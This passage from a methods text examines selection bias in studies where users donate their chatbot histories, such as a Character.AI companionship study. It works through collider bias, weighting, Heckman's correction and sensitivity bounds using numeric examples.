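By contrast, each extra point of trust in Facebook was associated with a 3-percentage-point fall in the chance of success, though one sentence in the paper's results states the opposite. Keusch and colleagues suggest that people who distrust Facebook were keen to find out what data it held about them. The same could happen with ChatGPT. If people who distrust OpenAI finish donating more often and also confide less in the assistant, the donated histories will contain too few personal conversations.

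Donors and non-donors reported using Facebook about equally often. This is limited reassurance, because everyone in the study was a regular user and frequency of use is a poor guide to what people do on the site. Researchers studying emotional support need to know whether people who seek support are more or less likely to donate.

What predicts donation on one platform may not predict it on another. According to Zhao and colleagues, *The platform matters* (Wedel, Ohme and colleagues, 2026) compared YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that donation rates and the predictors of donating differed. TikTok users were less likely to finish than users of the other three. A team that pools exports from ChatGPT and Character.AI could therefore mistake a difference in who donates for a difference in how people use the two services.

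People's stated willingness to donate is a poor predictor of whether they will. For *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, researchers asked people in 2022 how willing they would be to share social media data in hypothetical scenarios, then invited the same people to a real donation study nine months later. The correlation between stated willingness and actual donation was 0.28, so willingness accounted for only about 8% of the variation in who donated. Attitudes better predicted willingness, while demographic characteristics better predicted actual donation. A correction based on stated willingness would therefore adjust for the wrong traits.

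In a panel study, people decide at every wave whether to donate and which records to delete beforehand. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* examined whether these decisions stayed the same across two waves. If a donor sends everything in spring but removes her most private chats in autumn, she will appear to have changed how she uses the assistant.

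### Who donated their Character.AI chats

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the first Character.AI donation study, which surveyed people before asking for their chats. Of the 2,836 people who enrolled through Prolific, 1,417 were eligible: native English speakers in the United States who had used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three of its chatbots. The survey paid $4, and 1,131 people completed it. Of these, 237 (21%) donated chats for another $20.

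The researchers then estimated how each trait was related to donating when the others stayed the same. The table shows the clearest results.

| Trait | Coefficient | What it does to the odds of donating |
|---|---|---|
| One point higher on intensity of use | −0.57 | Multiplies them by 0.57 |
| One point higher on self-disclosure to chatbots | 0.38 | Multiplies them by 1.46 |
| One point higher on length of use | 0.25 | Multiplies them by 1.28 |
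| Single | 0.40 | Multiplies them by 1.49 |
| One point higher on well-being | −0.19 | Multiplies them by 0.83 |

According to the paper's text, donors used the chatbots more intensively, but according to the caption of its regression table, intensive users were less likely to donate. The coefficient supports the caption, with a 95% interval (−0.75 to −0.38) well below zero. If someone has a 21% chance of donating, an otherwise identical person who is one point higher on intensity would have a 13% chance.

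The text could still be true of a simple comparison of averages, because intensive users may also disclose more, and people who disclosed more were likelier to donate. But the text cites the regression, so the claim is probably a mistake. "Intensity" also covers more than time spent, since five of the seven questions asked about attachment and habit, such as whether people would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared.

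#### What the chats added

The survey gave two measures of companionship. Only 11.8% of respondents chose it as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described the relationship with words such as "friend" or "partner". For a third measure, the researchers used the 4,664 donated sessions, about 20 per donor on average. A model on their own server summarised each session, and GPT-4o classified the summaries. The researchers then calculated the share of each donor's sessions that involved companionship. Three people checked a sample and agreed with 97% of the summaries and 93% of the classifications.

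The paper reports that nearly all donors (92.9%) had at least one such session, but that only 47.8% of those who had not named companionship as their main purpose had one. The two figures can't both be right, because even if everyone who named companionship had donated, they would make up only 56% of the donors.

Emotional or social support came up in 80.3% of the donated Character.AI sessions, and romantic roleplay in 68.0%. These percentages cover only what donors chose to share, so they can't be treated as rates for Character.AI use in general. Donors were unusually willing to disclose personal matters, which would tend to raise the figures, but they could also leave out embarrassing conversations, which would tend to lower them.

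#### What the study found about well-being

Using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being on all three measures of companionship use, after adjustment for how intensively people used chatbots. The coefficient was −0.48 for people who named companionship as their main purpose, −0.32 for those who described a relationship, and −0.27 for the share of companionship sessions in the donated chats. The study was cross-sectional, so the association may exist because unhappy people sought company from chatbots.

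Other findings depended on how the researchers measured companionship use. Among people whose main purpose was companionship, more intensive use and more self-disclosure went with a larger gap in well-being. Neither pattern was clear in the descriptions of relationships. In the donated chats, the pattern for intensity was not significant, and the model for self-disclosure produced no estimate. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, but the association between companionship use and well-being was no stronger for them.

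Overall intensity was associated with higher well-being in the full sample (coefficient 0.27, 95% interval 0.19 to 0.35) but not in the analysis of donated chats (−0.08, 95% interval −0.27 to 0.12). The two models also measured companionship differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Fitting the survey model once to all 1,131 respondents and once to the 237 donors would be a cleaner check. If the coefficients differ by more than chance would allow, the donors' results don't generalize well to the other respondents.

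### An association that exists only among donors

Two things that are unrelated in the population can be associated among donors if both affect who donates. Suppose there are 1,000 chatbot users, half of them heavy users, and that half of both the heavy and the light users have low well-being. Use and well-being are then unrelated. Suppose also, as in the Character.AI study, that heavy users and people with high well-being are both less likely to donate.

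| Group | People | Share who donate | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light use, low well-being | 250 | 50% | 125 |
| Light use, high well-being | 250 | 30% | 75 |
| Heavy use, low well-being | 250 | 30% | 75 |
| Heavy use, high well-being | 250 | 10% | 25 |

Among the donors, 75 of 100 heavy users (75%) have low well-being, compared with 125 of 200 light users (62.5%). A team that had data only on the donors would conclude that heavy users were worse off. Statisticians call this collider bias because two influences meet in the same variable, here donation.

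The bias depends on how use and well-being combine to affect donation. If 18% of heavy users with high well-being donated instead of 10%, there would be 45 such donors. The share of donors with low well-being would then be 62.5% among both heavy and light users, and the false association would disappear. In that case, heavy use would cut the donation rate by the same proportion at both levels of well-being, from 50% to 30% among people with low well-being and from 30% to 18% among people with high well-being.

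In the Character.AI study, this kind of bias would lower the coefficient linking intensity to well-being, which is consistent with its change from 0.27 to −0.08. But the influences Zhang and colleagues estimated are weak and, by a rough calculation, would shift the coefficient by only a few hundredths, so something else must explain most of the change.

### Weighting donors to match everyone

Weighting gives more influence to donors from groups in which few people donated. Suppose a screening question identifies 500 heavy and 500 light users, and the team measures loneliness only after the upload, which is when Karnam and colleagues ran their survey. Suppose also that 30% of the heavy users and 10% of the light users donate.

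| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 500 | 500 |
| Donors | 150 | 50 |
| Donors' mean loneliness | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Weight for each donor | 1 ÷ 0.30 = 3.33 | 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 |
| People represented | 500 | 500 |

The donors' average loneliness is (150 × 2.6 + 50 × 2.0) ÷ 200 = 2.45. The weights make heavy and light users each count for half, as they do among the people invited, which lowers the average to 2.30.

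The weights make the estimate less precise, because 50 light users represent 500. If scores vary equally in both groups, the 200 weighted donors provide about as much information as 150 unweighted ones. The problem is much worse when donation rates are very low. If 1% of a group donates, each donor gets a weight of 100, so one unusual person could change the result. Researchers often cap such weights, which adds some bias but makes the estimate more precise.

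In practice, a team uses many traits at once. It uses data on everyone it invited to estimate each person's probability of donating, then weights each donor by 1 divided by that probability. The most useful traits are those related to both donation and the outcome, such as earlier loneliness, trust in researchers and willingness to disclose. Age and sex are easy to obtain but may have little to do with either. After weighting, the team should check that the donors resemble the full sample on traits it did not use to build the weights.

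Weighting changed the average in this example but not the difference between heavy and light users, which is 0.6 with or without weights. A correction that matters for describing a population may hardly affect a comparison within it. Weighting does remove the false association in the collider example, because the team knows everyone's use and well-being and can calculate the donation rate in each of the four groups.

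Weighting assumes that donors and non-donors with the same measured traits have the same average loneliness. Boeschoten and colleagues say this is more plausible when a survey has asked everyone, including those who decline to donate, about variables strongly related to the outcome. Weighting also can't represent people who had no chance of donating, such as users of employer-managed accounts if those accounts don't let them export their chats.

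### Heckman's correction

Suppose that among equally heavy users, the lonelier ones are keener to donate, for reasons the survey didn't measure. Weighting by use will then still overestimate loneliness. The economist James Heckman developed a model for a similar problem with wages, which researchers can observe only for people who work. It has two equations:

inclination to donate_i = γ·Z_i + u_i

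loneliness_i = β·X_i + e_i

A person donates if her inclination is above zero, and the team observes loneliness only for donors. Z contains the measured traits that predict donation, and X those that predict loneliness. The terms u and e contain everything else. The model assumes that both follow a bell curve, with correlation ρ. In the example, ρ is positive because unmeasured traits that make people lonelier also make them more inclined to donate.

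Among donors, expected loneliness is then

β·X_i + ρσ × λ(γ·Z_i), where λ(c) = φ(c) ÷ Φ(c)

Here σ is the standard deviation of e, Φ(c) is the probability of donating, and φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c. The correction term λ is larger for people who were less likely to donate. It is 1.16 for someone with a 30% chance of donating and 1.75 for someone with a 10% chance. Someone who donates despite a low chance of doing so probably has an unusually strong unmeasured reason, and if that reason is related to loneliness, her score will be unusual too.

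Suppose ρ is 0.3 and σ is 0.7. Heavy users who donate are then lonelier than heavy users in general by 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.16 = 0.24, and light users who donate are lonelier than light users in general by 0.37. Subtracting these amounts from the donors' means gives true means of 2.36 for heavy users and 1.63 for light users. Average loneliness falls from the weighted estimate of 2.30 to about 2.0, and the difference between heavy and light users grows from 0.6 to 0.73.

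#### Why the model needs something that affects only donation

The team doesn't know ρ, so it has to estimate ρσ from the donors' data by adding λ to the loneliness equation. If Z and X contain the same traits, λ is a curved function of variables already in the equation. The curve is nearly straight over much of its range, so the team can hardly separate the effect of selection from the ordinary influence of those traits. The estimate then depends on the assumption about bell curves.

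The solution is a variable that affects whether people donate but doesn't itself affect their loneliness. A team can create one by randomising the payment. Suppose it offers half of the light users €10 and the other half €30, and 10% of the first half and 30% of the second donate. If unmeasured traits don't matter, the donors in both halves should be equally lonely on average. With the numbers above, those who donated for €10 would be lonelier by 0.37 − 0.24 = 0.13, and the team can work out from this difference how strong the selection is.

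The variable also has to change the donation rate substantially. Keusch and colleagues randomly told some people that donating would make their survey answers more valuable, and others that not donating would make their answers less valuable. Random assignment made the wording unrelated to people's traits, but the wording made no detectable difference to who donated, so it would be useless for this purpose.

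#### Did the Character.AI study have such a variable?

To correct their analysis of the chats for who donated, Zhang and colleagues predicted donation from five variables: length of use, two indicators of gender, age and being single. All five also appear in their equation for well-being. They left out intensity, self-disclosure and well-being, although their own regression had linked all three to donating.

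The results look as one would expect if the two equations were hard to separate. In the survey model, the 95% interval for being single ran from −0.62 to −0.31. In the corrected model it ran from −0.97 to 0.48, almost five times as wide. The drop in sample size from 1,131 people to 237 would by itself make it only about twice as wide. The interval for intensity, which was not in the donation equation, widened by roughly the amount expected from the smaller sample.

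Heckman's model was also an awkward choice because it deals with missing outcomes, whereas the researchers had everyone's well-being scores but lacked the non-donors' chats. They could have weighted the donors using all the predictors of donation they had found, including well-being. The main finding doesn't depend on the correction, though. Both survey measures linked companionship to lower well-being, in estimates that used all 1,131 respondents. The chat analysis agrees, but it adds less independent support than a well-corrected one would.

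### How far unmeasured differences could change the result

Without a variable that affects only donation, a team can still work out how much selection could matter. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people donate, and 40% of the donors asked ChatGPT for emotional support last month. The true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the other 800 did, to 88%, if all of them did. These bounds require no assumptions about who donates, but they are too wide to be very useful.

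Modest assumptions narrow the bounds. If the team is confident that the rate among non-donors is between 20% and 60%, the true share is between 24% and 56%. Readers who disagree with that range can substitute their own. Raising the donation rate also narrows the bounds, which would run from 24% to 64% with 600 donors and no assumptions.

To compare groups, the team can do a sensitivity analysis, running the Heckman calculation with several chosen values of ρ instead of trying to estimate it. The table shows the results for the 150 heavy and 50 light users, with correlations of 0.3 or −0.3.

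| Among people with equal use, who is keener to donate? | Heavy users' mean | Light users' mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lonelier nor less lonely people | 2.60 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| Lonelier people in both groups | 2.36 | 1.63 | 0.73 |
| Less lonely people in both groups | 2.84 | 2.37 | 0.47 |
| Lonelier heavy users, but less lonely light users | 2.36 | 2.37 | −0.01 |

If loneliness affects donation in the same way in both groups, the difference remains, and even a correlation of −1 would leave it at about 0.18. But if loneliness affects donation in opposite directions, two fairly modest correlations are enough to remove the difference completely. The effects could be opposite if lonely heavy users donated because they wanted someone to see what they were going through, while lonely light users refused because they were more private. The team should therefore ask people in both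 groups why they accepted or refused.

### When a selected sample is good enough

An ordinary regression among donors can correctly estimate the association between ChatGPT use and loneliness even if donors don't resemble the population, as long as donation depends only on how people use ChatGPT and on traits the model includes. Heavy users may be over-represented, but those who donate are then, on average, as lonely as similar heavy users who don't. The estimate can be biased if loneliness itself, or something unmeasured that goes with it, affects who donates.

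Comparing each donor with herself over time removes the bias from stable traits that affect who donates, but it doesn't help if donation depends on what changed. People who became miserable while using a chatbot heavily may not want to open those conversations again. If they refuse to donate, the heavy users who do donate will mostly be people whose use did them no harm.

Randomising people after they donate gives a fair comparison, however unusual the donors are. Suppose 400 people upload their histories, and the team then pays a random half to stop using ChatGPT for two weeks. Both halves were selected in the same way, so apart from chance they differ only in what the team asked of them. The two groups can still become unbalanced if people drop out later, or if the team asks for data only after the treatment, as in the Stanford deactivation experiment.

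The experiment measures the effect on donors, which may differ from the effect on everyone. Suppose stopping ChatGPT use reduces loneliness by 0.20 among heavy users and 0.10 among light users. If three-quarters of the donors are heavy users, the experiment will find an average reduction of 0.175, but the average would be 0.15 in a population with equal numbers of heavy and light users. The team can correct for this with the same weights as before, but only for traits it has measured. If stopping helps people who confide in ChatGPT more than it helps others, and the team never asked non-donors how much they confide, it can't tell how far the result applies to non-donors.
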